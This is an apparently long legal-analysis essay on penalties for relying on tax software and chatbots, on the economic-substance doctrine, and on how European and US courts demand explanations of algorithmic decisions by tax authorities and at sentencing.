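Courts have dealt with tax software for years, mostly in cases where someone entered the wrong information. Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense* (2022) concerns Candice and Randall Busch, who had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. According to the couple, their program did not accept cents, so the return showed a deduction of $2,120,125. That eliminated their tax for the year, and they got back everything their employers had withheld.

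The judge accepted that honest mistakes happen, but held that the couple's real mistake was not reviewing the return. The deduction was at least two digits longer than any other number on the page, and they would probably have noticed the error at a quick glance. The couple had to pay the penalty.

In *Olsen*, the court excused Kurt Olsen from a $1,859 penalty because he had made an isolated mistake despite a real effort to get his tax return right. His wife had received interest from a trust, reported on a form that neither of them had seen before. He bought a more advanced version of his tax software to handle it and entered the trust's name and number correctly, but he made a mistake that kept the interest off the return. He then reviewed the return with the program's checking features and still missed the error.

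Neither decision is a precedent for other cases, but the two are consistent. In both, the result depended on the taxpayer's own checking, and the software was not an excuse. Marr, in *You’re Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, nevertheless criticised *Olsen* for wrongly approving the "TurboTax defense". Other taxpayers have failed with that defence. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes one who blamed TurboTax for a loss deduction that he could not document. The court upheld his penalties and repeated an older remark that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it.

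Businesses have the same problem with software they buy to report payments. Penalties of $250 per mistake can add up to $3 million. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) explains that a business can avoid these penalties by showing that the mistakes were due to reasonable cause and not wilful neglect.

### Wrong advice from a program

A chatbot raises a different problem, because the taxpayer may type in everything correctly and get a wrong answer about the law. The closest case so far is *Jiaxing Huang v. United States of America* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Huang received gifts from her parents abroad to help her move to the US and buy a house. TurboTax told her that people who receive gifts don't have to report them. That is wrong for large gifts from abroad, and the IRS charged her more than $91,000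 for filing the required forms late. (It later doubled part of the penalty by mistake and then reduced the total to about $36,500.)

Huang argued that TurboTax was a competent professional under the *Neonatology* test. The government asked the court to dismiss her claim, partly because another taxpayer in the same district had lost with a similar argument in 2018. The judge pointed out that the earlier case had been decided after the court considered the evidence. He let Huang's claim proceed because her inexperience, the complexity of the rules and her prompt correction could together amount to reasonable cause.

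The ruling concerned a late-filing penalty, although the court used much the same idea of reasonable cause. It did not decide whether software can be a professional. The judge cited *Olsen* for the idea that good-faith reliance on software can support the defence, but that overstates *Olsen*, because the program in that case had not given the taxpayer wrong advice.

Huang has a better argument under *United States v. Boyle* (1985), a Supreme Court case about an executor whose lawyer filed a tax return late. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* explains that the court distinguished advice on the law, which can be reasonable cause, from duties such as filing on time, which a taxpayer can't hand to someone else. Huang missed the deadline because of what the program told her about the law. The article describes AI as a tool and not an adviser, which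 would defeat her claim if courts agreed.

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether reliance on a chatbot is reasonable cause for an accuracy penalty. Tax courts' AI decisions concern invented citations. *A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes *Clinco* (2026), in which a Tax Court judge warned that such citations can make a taxpayer's case collapse. Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal* describes a British case in which a woman argued that she had a reasonable excuse for not reporting a capital gain, citing nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. She had used AI material to argue her case, not to decide whether to report the gain.

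Wood reports that the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a unit of the IRS that helps taxpayers, thinks AI advice is unlikely to count as reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it. That view does not bind courts. But the service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) warned the public that chatbots may get complex questions wrong, which will make it harder for a taxpayer to claim she had no reason to doubt their advice.

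Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) suggest that relying on a tax tool might become reasonable once many people rely on it. All three work for Blue J Legal, which sells AI tools for tax, so they have an interest in the answer. A tool's popularity is also weak evidence of whether a particular taxpayer took care. Their argument would be stronger for a tool with published error rates on ordinary returns.

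A taxpayer would have a more sympathetic case if the wrong advice came from the government. California's sales tax agency began using generative AI in August 2025 to help its staff answer taxpayers' questions. *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (Hollingsworth, 2025) raises the possibility that people who follow a wrong answer will face penalties.

### Economic substance

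The economic-substance rule is a greater danger for a strategy that a program found by optimisation. Congress wrote this long-standing court doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the rule is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than saving federal income tax.

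Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds Tax Penalties Against Taxpayer’s Insurance Scheme* (2026) reports a case in which the taxpayer failed both parts. It involved a "microcaptive", a small insurance company that belongs to the owner of the business it insures. The business deducts the premiums, while the insurer can choose to pay no tax on them. If the insurance isn't genuine, the owner has only moved money from one of their companies to the other.

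The penalty is 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains 40 Percent Accuracy-Related Penalties in Microcaptive Insurance Case* (2026) reports one use of the higher rate. Congress excluded this penalty from the reasonable-cause defence, so even a human adviser's careful opinion doesn't remove it. It therefore doesn't matter whether a chatbot counts as a competent professional.

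The rule doesn't reach every choice made for tax reasons. A worker who pays into a pension to get the deduction is doing what Congress wanted. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court held that a court must first determine whether the doctrine is relevant to the transaction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026). That step gives ordinary tax planning some protection, but it probably gives little to a chain of companies that nobody would create without the tax saving.

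An optimising program can easily produce such a chain. The loophole prototype described earlier ranked its plans by profit after tax minus set-up costs, so it could rank a plan first purely for its tax result. The taxpayer's own purpose is what counts, and a program cannot supply it. If she adopts a plan because the program ranked it first, her purpose was to save tax.

A reviewer can test for this by rerunning the program with every tax rate set to zero. Suppose a plan saves $100,000 in tax, costs $15,000 in fees and earns $2,000 from investments. Without taxes, it loses $13,000, and the program would reject it. The statute counts an expected profit in the taxpayer's favour only if it is substantial compared with the tax benefit, and this plan has no profit. o1-preview's common trust fund plan would probably fail the same way.

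A taxpayer is safer starting from a business need. For example, a company that wants a warehouse in Rotterdam can have a program compare the tax on several ways of owning it. The company has a reason for the warehouse that doesn't depend on the program's output. But if the plan with the lowest tax also includes a Bermudan company that does nothing, the need for a warehouse doesn't explain why that company is included.

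A language model could easily write a reason for the Bermudan company after the deal, such as "centralised management of group risk", but this would not help if nobody had that reason at the time. The corporations in *Neonatology* tried something similar when they described the excess premiums as pay for the doctors' work. The court held that the answer depended on the company's intent when it made the payments, and that a company cannot form that intent after the IRS objects. The ruling was about pay, but the reasoning applies equally to business purposes. Emails and budgets from before the deal are much better evidence than a polished memo written afterwards.

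### The British rule

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, depends less on purpose and more on how strange the plan is. It applies to an abusive arrangement if saving tax was one of its main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax provisions involved. Signs of abuse include contrived or abnormal steps and the exploitation of a gap in the law.

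A genuine business purpose helps less under this rule, because a plan can have one and still be abusive, but a plan that exists only to save tax may survive if it fits the policy behind the law. Optimising programs tend to find the unusual combinations that this rule was meant to catch. The tax authority has to prove abuse and must first get an opinion from an independent panel. The penalty is 60% of the tax advantage.

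British taxpayers who rely on human advisers are not automatically protected from penalties either. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* describes a 2026 case in which advisers had repeatedly told two pension administrators that they didn't need to answer official notices. A tribunal upheld the finding that the administrators had no reasonable excuse, but it set aside the approach used to decide the size of their penalties.

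### What a failed strategy costs

Suppose a strategy saves an American taxpayer $100,000, and a court disallows it. Her correct tax is $500,000, so the understatement is well above the 10% threshold. The amounts below leave out interest and professional fees:

| Result | Penalty | Tax and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause and good faith | $0 | $100,000 |
| Ordinary accuracy penalty | $20,000 | $120,000 |
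| No economic substance, adequately disclosed | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| No economic substance, not disclosed | $40,000 | $140,000 |

The penalties in the table are not added together, so she never pays 60%. If her correct tax were $2 million, the understatement would be below the threshold, and the IRS would have to rely on negligence or the economic-substance rule instead.

Neither rate would stop someone who was willing to gamble. She gains $100,000 if the strategy works and loses only the penalty P if it fails, because she owed the tax anyway. If f is the chance of failure, she breaks even when

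100,000 × (1 − f) = P × f

With a penalty of $20,000, the strategy saves money on average unless its chance of failing is above 83%. With a penalty of $40,000, that threshold falls to 71%. A program that counts the penalty only as a cost would therefore recommend many plans that will probably lose in court, unless its designer makes it reject plans below a chosen level of legal confidence.

### The company that supplied the answer

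A taxpayer who is penalized after relying on tax software may want the software company to pay the penalty. But software contracts commonly limit the company's liability and tell users to consult a professional. These terms can weaken her claim against the company and give the IRS a reason to call her reliance unreasonable.

If a human adviser used the software for the taxpayer, the adviser remains responsible. Alarie and colleagues think developers should still be accountable for how well their tools work, and they recommend contracts that divide the risk between adviser and developer. Such contracts may settle who pays when a firm loses money, but they don't help a taxpayer who asked a chatbot directly.

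People who face AI users in court have also started to sue AI companies. Nippon Life, an insurer, accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because ChatGPT allegedly acted as legal adviser to a woman in a dispute with the insurer. According to National Law Review, the complaint alleges that she uploaded messages from her lawyer and asked ChatGPT whether she was being "gaslighted", that ChatGPT agreed, and that she then fired her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen her case. The unlicensed-practice theory would fit tax advice less well than court filings, because people in the US can legally prepare tax returns and advise on them without a law licence.

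Companies that sell tax strategies may also have to report them. Under US law, a "material adviser" who helps to organise, sell or carry out a reportable transaction, and earns more than a set amount from it, must report it to the IRS and keep a list of clients. Reportable transactions include schemes that the IRS has listed, some that produce very large losses, and some that advisers sell under a promise of secrecy or for a refundable fee. Even an aggressive new plan may fit none of these categories.

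A firm that sold a machine-found tax plan for a large fee and required its clients to keep it secret would probably have to report the plan. The developer of a general chatbot that gave a subscriber the same plan probably would not, because the developer earns almost nothing from the plan and may not know it exists. The UK and the EU also require promoters or other intermediaries to report schemes that have certain features, which could cover a new plan that nobody has listed.

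### Whether the chat is private

The IRS may be able to obtain a taxpayer's chatbot conversations. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered a defendant's exchanges with the public version of Claude, which he had used to plan his defence. According to Thomson Reuters' *Tax Practitioner Warns of AI Accuracy, Privacy Risks*, the court found that he could not reasonably expect confidentiality after voluntarily giving the information to an outside company.

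That case was a criminal one involving a public chatbot, and a court might treat a secure system differently if a lawyer told her client to use it. Either way, a taxpayer who wants to prove good-faith reliance would have to produce her exchange with the machine. If the exchange begins with her asking for any structure that reduces her tax to zero, it may defeat her claim that she had a business purpose.

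## What explanation do courts demand when a tax authority uses an algorithm?

European courts generally require an explanation that lets the taxpayer understand a result and contest it, but they have not insisted that the taxpayer receive the source code. The clearest statement of this duty comes from a dispute about a mobile phone contract. Few of the tax and benefits cases so far have involved machine learning.

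### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, assessed her automatically and reported that her credit wasn't good enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

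The little the company had told her didn't match what had happened. It said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted her to see scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

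The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

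The word "actually" makes this a duty to explain faithfully. If the company marked CK down because of her address, it can't cite her age instead, however sensible that sounds. The company also had to explain why the result it disclosed to her differed from the one that lost her the contract.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote found inefficient for detecting errors in the data. The same article of the GDPR partly solves this problem, because it separately entitles people to see their data. CK could learn that a different address would have changed her score, and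 then check which address the company had on file.

CK still can't easily tell whether the counterfactual is true. The Vienna court worried that a company could give false information if nobody could verify it. The CJEU did not give CK a general right to see other people's scores. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not settle the matter in advance.

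### From a credit score to an audit score

The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies, so in principle a taxpayer can use the judgment against a tax authority. But the right to this explanation covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An authority can reply that an official decides whom to audit and uses the score only as advice.

The CJEU weakened that reply in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on the score. If officers audit 97 of every 100 returns that score above 90 and hardly any of the others, a judge could well find that they draw strongly on the score. It is less clear that being selected for an audit affects the taxpayer seriously enough, since an audit may not change the tax owed.

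The GDPR also allows countries to restrict the right by law to protect tax collection, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The regulation protects only individuals, so a self-employed plumber might be able to demand an explanation that a competitor trading through a company could not. No published ruling from 2026 seems to have applied *Dun & Bradstreet* to a tax authority's risk score, so these limits remain largely untested.

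### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

In 2022 the CJEU dealt with opaque systems more directly in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to the authorities, who compare it with police databases and "pre-determined criteria" for finding terrorists and serious criminals. Biltgen (2024), a judge of the court, recalls in the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* that five out of six people the automated check identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

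The judges held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a machine-learning system can change them or their weighting without human intervention or review. They added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, which could deprive people of an effective remedy in court.

The prohibition is narrower than a general ban on machine learning. The judges were interpreting a phrase in a directive about air travel, and the exact scope of the prohibition is debatable, according to an article in Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog. Much of that scope depends on what counts as changing without review. A tax authority might train a model on last year's returns, have officials approve it, and leave it fixed until the next version. That model doesn't modify itself, so it may fall outside the prohibition even if nobody can explain its scores.

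The court's requirements for judicial review are likely to matter more for tax. Officials must individually review every match before they act on it, and prefer the result of their own review to the computer's. They must also keep records of both. The person affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge, and in principle she too, must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them.

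However, the authorities do not necessarily have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. In *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Evelien Brouwer asks how passengers can judge their chances in court without knowing the criteria. This is a fair objection, especially for those who would have to pay a lawyer to find out. Still, it is much better for a judge to be able to inspect the criteria than to have to take the authority's word for them.

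Brouwer also notes that the court relied on an earlier case about visas. The Dutch authorities had refused visas because other countries objected, without telling the applicants what the objections were. The CJEU held that applicants must be able to learn the reasons, and that national authorities have a general duty to give reasons when they implement EU law. Value added tax (VAT) is based on EU directives, so this duty should cover refusals of VAT refunds. It applies less to income tax, which is largely governed by national law.

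An even older case involved no prediction. In 2003 the European Commission took Spain to court for turning away two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The database gave no reasons for the alerts. In 2006 the CJEU held that Spain should have checked whether the two were a genuine threat before refusing them, and that Germany had to supply the information Spain needed to check. Biltgen includes the case in his account of automated decisions because Spain had treated a database hit as a decision. A tax officer who denies a refund because another department's system has flagged the claim makes much the same mistake.

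### Which systems used machine learning?

The leading European tax and benefits cases involved quite different technology:

| System | What it did | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch property valuation | Estimated the value of every home from recent sales | Statistical models, which officials don't call AI |
| SyRI (Netherlands) | Linked government records to flag possible fraud | The state denied that it was self-learning, and the court could not check |
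| eKasa (Slovakia) | Sent receipts from shops to the tax authority, which could analyse them for risk | Not in the cash registers; the ruling covers automated analysis of any kind |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications for risk | Yes, a self-learning model |
| UK research tax credits | Allegedly wrote letters to companies | Yes, if staff used chatbots as alleged |

Whether a valuation model is called "AI" matters less than it may seem to, because a homeowner has the same problem with any calculation she can't see. According to Waarderingskamer's *How is the WOZ value assessed?*, the Dutch model uses information about the homes sold to match their prices as closely as possible, and then estimates the value of unsold homes. That is learning from data in a broad sense, though an ordinary statistical formula is far easier to explain than a neural network. A court that limited its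 demands to "AI" would invite arguments about definitions.

### The value of a Dutch house

Dutch municipalities estimate the value of every property each year, and owners pay tax on the estimate. In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a case where an owner disputing a valuation wanted to check the information behind it. The court held that when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions in that process available for checking. Otherwise the owner cannot see how the program reached its result and is at a disadvantage in court.

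Unlike the GDPR's rule, this one also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so an official's signature at the end doesn't remove the duty. The court also focused on what the owner needs to argue her case, such as a comparable sale that the model should have excluded or an assumption about the condition of her roof.

AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value* describes a later case in which a municipality could not comply. A man in Castricum disputed a valuation of €320,000, arguing that an earthquake had damaged his house. A magnitude 2 earthquake had occurred ten kilometres away in 1997, but he declined all nine of the municipality's offers to inspect the damage. When he asked how the computer had arrived at that figure, the municipality could not explain it.

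The Amsterdam court of appeal accepted that the municipality had broken the law and ordered it to pay the costs of the case. But the court upheld the valuation because prices per square metre for nearby homes sold around 2016 were consistent with it.

Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar, told AlgorithmWatch that the court should have annulled the assessment. She worries that judges will accept results from black boxes as long as they look reasonable. The court's approach is defensible for a house price, because the legal test is what the house would sell for, and nearby sales are evidence of that whether or not the algorithm used them. The municipality had found a legal justification that didn't depend on the model, so annulling the assessment might only have led it to issue the same figure with better reasons. But van Eck is right to worry, because a municipality that has to pay an occasional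 owner's costs has little reason to replace software it can't explain.

The same reasoning would not work for a risk score, because nearby sales can't show why a municipality investigated one owner and not another.

A valuation can be just as opaque without a computer. Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office that advises the Dutch Supreme Court, published an opinion on a dispute over a school building, which the tax official valued at about €10.2 million and the owner at about €7.9 million. They disagreed about how much the building would be worth at the end of its assumed life. The official took his percentages from a national valuation guide, which gave no evidence for them. The appeal court said it was a pity that nobody could see where the figures came from, but still required the owner to disprove them.

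The Advocate General, whose opinions advise the court but don't bind it, thought the owner's appeal should succeed. In his view, an owner who accepts the guide's figures in general should have to prove that her building is an exception. If she disputes the figures themselves, the official should have to defend them. That would be a good rule for algorithms too, because a taxpayer shouldn't have to prove a number wrong when the authority can't show how it was calculated.

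### Two risk systems whose laws failed

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, allowed Dutch agencies, including the tax administration, to combine their records and look for signs of fraud in benefits, tax and employment. The records might show that a person received a single person's benefit while someone else was registered at her address. The system listed people worth investigating. Agencies used it in particular neighbourhoods and did not have to tell residents individually that they were on the list.

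Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the government over SyRI. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. It also denied that SyRI was self-learning. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that it could not verify the government's description of the system because the government had withheld the necessary information. The law also allowed more advanced methods.

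The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to check. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could rule out that the system disadvantaged people because they were poor or came from migrant families.

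The ruling stopped SyRI without requiring an explanation for any particular person. It is a lower court's decision about one law, and it does not prohibit risk scoring. It matters beyond that law because the court let the government keep its model secret but then did not accept the government's own description of the model as proof that the safeguards were good enough.

The Slovak Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about the eKasa law, under which cash registers send receipts to the tax authority over the internet as customers pay. After members of parliament challenged the law, the court objected to the collection of data that could identify customers and struck down parts of the law. It also considered what the authority could do with so much information about businesses, such as scoring a restaurant as risky because its evening takings are lower than its neighbours'.

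The court held that if the state wants to assess people automatically, legislation must provide specific safeguards, including transparency about the system, supervision of how it works as a whole, and a way for individuals to challenge mistakes. Supervision is useful because an unfair pattern may not be visible in any one file. For example, a restaurant owner can show that her own takings were correct, but only someone with access to all the scores can check whether the system flags Roma-owned restaurants twice as often as others.

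### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal did far more damage than any of these systems, and explaining the algorithm would have prevented only part of that damage. The tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Verfassungsblog reports that the selection relied on criteria such as dual nationality and on apparently neutral ones such as postcode, which can also lead to discrimination.

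The officials who examined a high-risk application did not know why the model had given it a high score, so they couldn't test the reason for suspicion. Many other families came to the authorities' attention without the model, because officials investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used them.

Under the rules, a small mistake could then leave a parent with a large debt. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share could have to return all of it. The highest administrative court for these cases upheld this approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and at the end of that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for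 unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

An explanation of the risk scores could have exposed the use of nationality much earlier. It would not have helped a parent whose only mistake was the missing €200, because judges at the time accepted the rule behind the €10,000 demand. She needed a court to reject that rule, or at least to ask whether the result was proportionate.

### Did HMRC use AI to answer research claims?

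A taxpayer has to know that the authority used an algorithm before she can ask for an explanation. In the United Kingdom, Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development (R&D), spent almost two years trying to find out. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), asking how its R&D compliance team used language models, what happened to the confidential information companies submitted, and what rules staff had to follow.

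HMRC confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it, arguing that disclosure could harm tax collection. It gave the same answer after an internal review. When Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law, HMRC changed its position and said it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner agreed.

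Elsbury appealed and won. *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, compares HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle. The tribunal also found that neither HMRC nor the Commissioner had produced evidence that an answer would increase fraud. It thought it plausible that honest companies were giving up on claims because they didn't trust the letters they received. Elsbury knew of small businesses that had repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000 rather than argue with letters that looked machine-written.

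The tribunal found that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, but the evidence was weak. Elsbury pointed to American spellings, em dashes, and convincing paragraphs that did not match the facts of the claim, all of which also appear in human writing. Nobody challenged his evidence, because the Commissioner did not attend the hearing. Elsbury has a commercial interest in how HMRC treats R&D claims, although that doesn't make his questions less reasonable.

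The order required HMRC to state whether it held the information Elsbury had requested, and then either supply it or give a proper refusal. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) and *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* (Hussey, 2025) both overstate the order, describing it as a duty to disclose whether HMRC had used AI. The case was about disclosing the use of AI, so no company learned from it why HMRC had rejected its claim.

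HMRC replied that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". According to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI*, advisers familiar with the matter claimed that individual caseworkers had still used AI tools on R&D claims in 2023. A source told the Financial Times that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" for using AI in correspondence. Elsbury called HMRC's reply "smoke and mirrors". HMRC maintained that humans open, manage and decide its enquiries, and said that staff who misuse AI face disciplinary action.

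Both accounts could be true, since some members of a team can paste claims into a public chatbot even if the team has no approved AI tool. HMRC's first answer, that it held the information, doesn't show that staff used AI, because Elsbury had also asked about policies and future plans, and an authority can have a policy on chatbots without using them.

Unauthorised use is the hardest kind to explain afterwards. An official system has a version number, documentation and probably a log. If a caseworker asked a chatbot for reasons to reject a claim and kept no copy, even HMRC may not know which sentences in the letter came from the model. The company can still contest the reasons in the letter, but it has no way to find out whether the caseworker ever considered them.

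### Would taxpayers game a known system?

In *Elsbury*, HMRC argued that disclosing details of its methods would show where it concentrates its resources and help people evade its controls. The Dutch government made a similar argument about SyRI. The argument is strong for exact thresholds.

Suppose an audit model flags any café whose travel costs exceed 5% of its sales, and the rule becomes public. A dishonest owner with sales of €400,000 and no real travel costs can invent €19,900 of them without being flagged. At a tax rate of 25%, this saves her €4,975. If the authority also audits 3% of unflagged returns at random and always discovers the fraud, the trick pays on average unless the penalty exceeds

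4,975 × 0.97 / 0.03 ≈ €161,000

Few tax systems would impose a penalty that large for a fraud of this size, so random audits alone can't replace a secret threshold. A simulation by He of firms that cluster just inside a legal limit also supports the argument a little.

The argument is much weaker for general information. A fraudster gains very little from knowing that HMRC uses a language model to draft letters. Knowing that an authority compares cafés with other cafés doesn't help her much either, because she doesn't know how far she can go before she stands out. The First-tier Tribunal was right to ask how the particular information Elsbury wanted would lead to fraud.

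Telling taxpayers what triggers an audit can also improve their behavior. If companies learn that missing invoices often lead to an audit, many will keep their invoices. An indicator is worth hiding mainly when a dishonest taxpayer can easily change it without becoming more honest.

Secrecy conflicts most directly with the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested for CK. If the authority tells the café owner that travel costs of €19,900 would have kept her out of an audit, it reveals the threshold, and she can tell other owners. The authority could instead tell her that her travel costs were high for a café of her size, without revealing the threshold. She could then use her tickets and hotel bills to defend the deduction, but she couldn't check whether the model relied on travel costs.

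A judge who sees the model in confidence can do that check. *Dun & Bradstreet* provides for this for trade secrets, and *Ligue des droits humains* for passenger data. Verfassungsblog describes an earlier national security case in which the CJEU required the state to prove to an independent court that full disclosure would do harm. Tax collection is hardly a stronger reason for secrecy than national security, so a tax authority should not face an easier test. A judge can't evaluate a neural network by reading it, so she would need an expert like the one the Vienna court appointed, and preferably a chance to run the model on altered returns.

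### A minimum standard for tax

Kuźniacki, Almada and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Tax Law* that tax needs a minimum legal standard of explanation. They found that neither the binding laws nor the voluntary guidelines of the time provided one, since these barely covered tax. Their main reason for wanting a standard is the constitutional requirement that a tax authority justify its decisions with legal arguments that citizens can question, because a correlation in the data does not count as one.

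They would have officials turn the technical explanation into a justification by telling the taxpayer how the system arrived at its result, what part the result played in the final decision, and whether the result is valid under the law. For example, if a café owner claimed a VAT refund of €12,000, the authority might tell her that the system flagged her claim because it was three times the average for similar cafés. The flag led an officer to request her invoices, and five were missing. The law allows no refund without an invoice, so he reduced the refund by the VAT on those five purchases.

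The missing invoices are enough to justify the reduction. The rest of the explanation lets her object to being selected, for example because the system compared her with cafés that don't serve hot food. It also makes it harder for the officer to pretend he reached his conclusion independently when he only approved the flag.

Kuźniacki and colleagues think explanations of individual decisions suit taxpayers best, while courts might also need a simplified model of the system's general behaviour. This makes sense, because a judge who saw one file at a time could easily miss discrimination. But both kinds of explanation are usually post-hoc, and the methods that produce them can misrepresent how the system works. Several members of the same team later tried such methods on the Buenos Aires fraud detector and found none good enough for direct use in tax decisions.

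*Dun & Bradstreet* has since set part of the standard by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". It doesn't require officials to explain how an algorithm's output affected decisions they made themselves. That is probably the more important gap for tax, since authorities usually keep a person involved.

### Tax under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap because it mostly leaves out ordinary tax administration. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing returns for audit or assessing tax. The list includes some law enforcement systems, but under the Act's preamble, systems intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not be classed among them. A system that helps investigate criminal tax fraud may still be.

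The classification matters because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if the machine did not decide alone. It is close to what Kuźniacki and colleagues wanted for tax, but a taxpayer whom a model has selected for an ordinary audit generally can't use it.

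The list of high-risk uses covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal would therefore probably be high-risk, even though a tax administration ran it. If the same administration used a similar model to pick the same parent's income tax return for audit, that model probably would not be high-risk.

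The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. According to National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The right to an explanation depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help anyone much before December 2027. Until then, a parent who wants to know why a benefits model flagged her has to rely on the GDPR and her own country's rules on giving reasons.

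## When may a judge rely on the output of a system that nobody can inspect?

A judge has good grounds to rely on a closed system if tests show that it is accurate in cases like the one before her. Tests can show this without revealing how the system works. But they may not give the person who loses a way to contest the result in her own case, and US courts have done less to protect her. What the law requires also depends on how the output reaches the judge:

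| How the output reaches the judge | What governs it in US federal courts |
|---|---|
| An expert witness relies on it | Rule 702, the rule on expert evidence |
| An ordinary witness reports it, or a party submits a printout | No specific rule; proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap |
| A report for sentencing includes it | Mainly the constitutional right to due process |
| The judge asks a system herself | Codes of judicial conduct and court guidance |

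States have their own evidence rules, but the same gaps can arise under them. The US Tax Court follows the federal rules of evidence, so the first two rows also apply to tax trials.

### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without the owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. The state said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while he said he had driven it only afterwards. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with similar people. The report rated Loomis a high risk, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

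Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments.

The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score and argue that the result was wrong. But if the program gave far too much weight to an old offence, his record would still be accurate and he would find nothing to correct.

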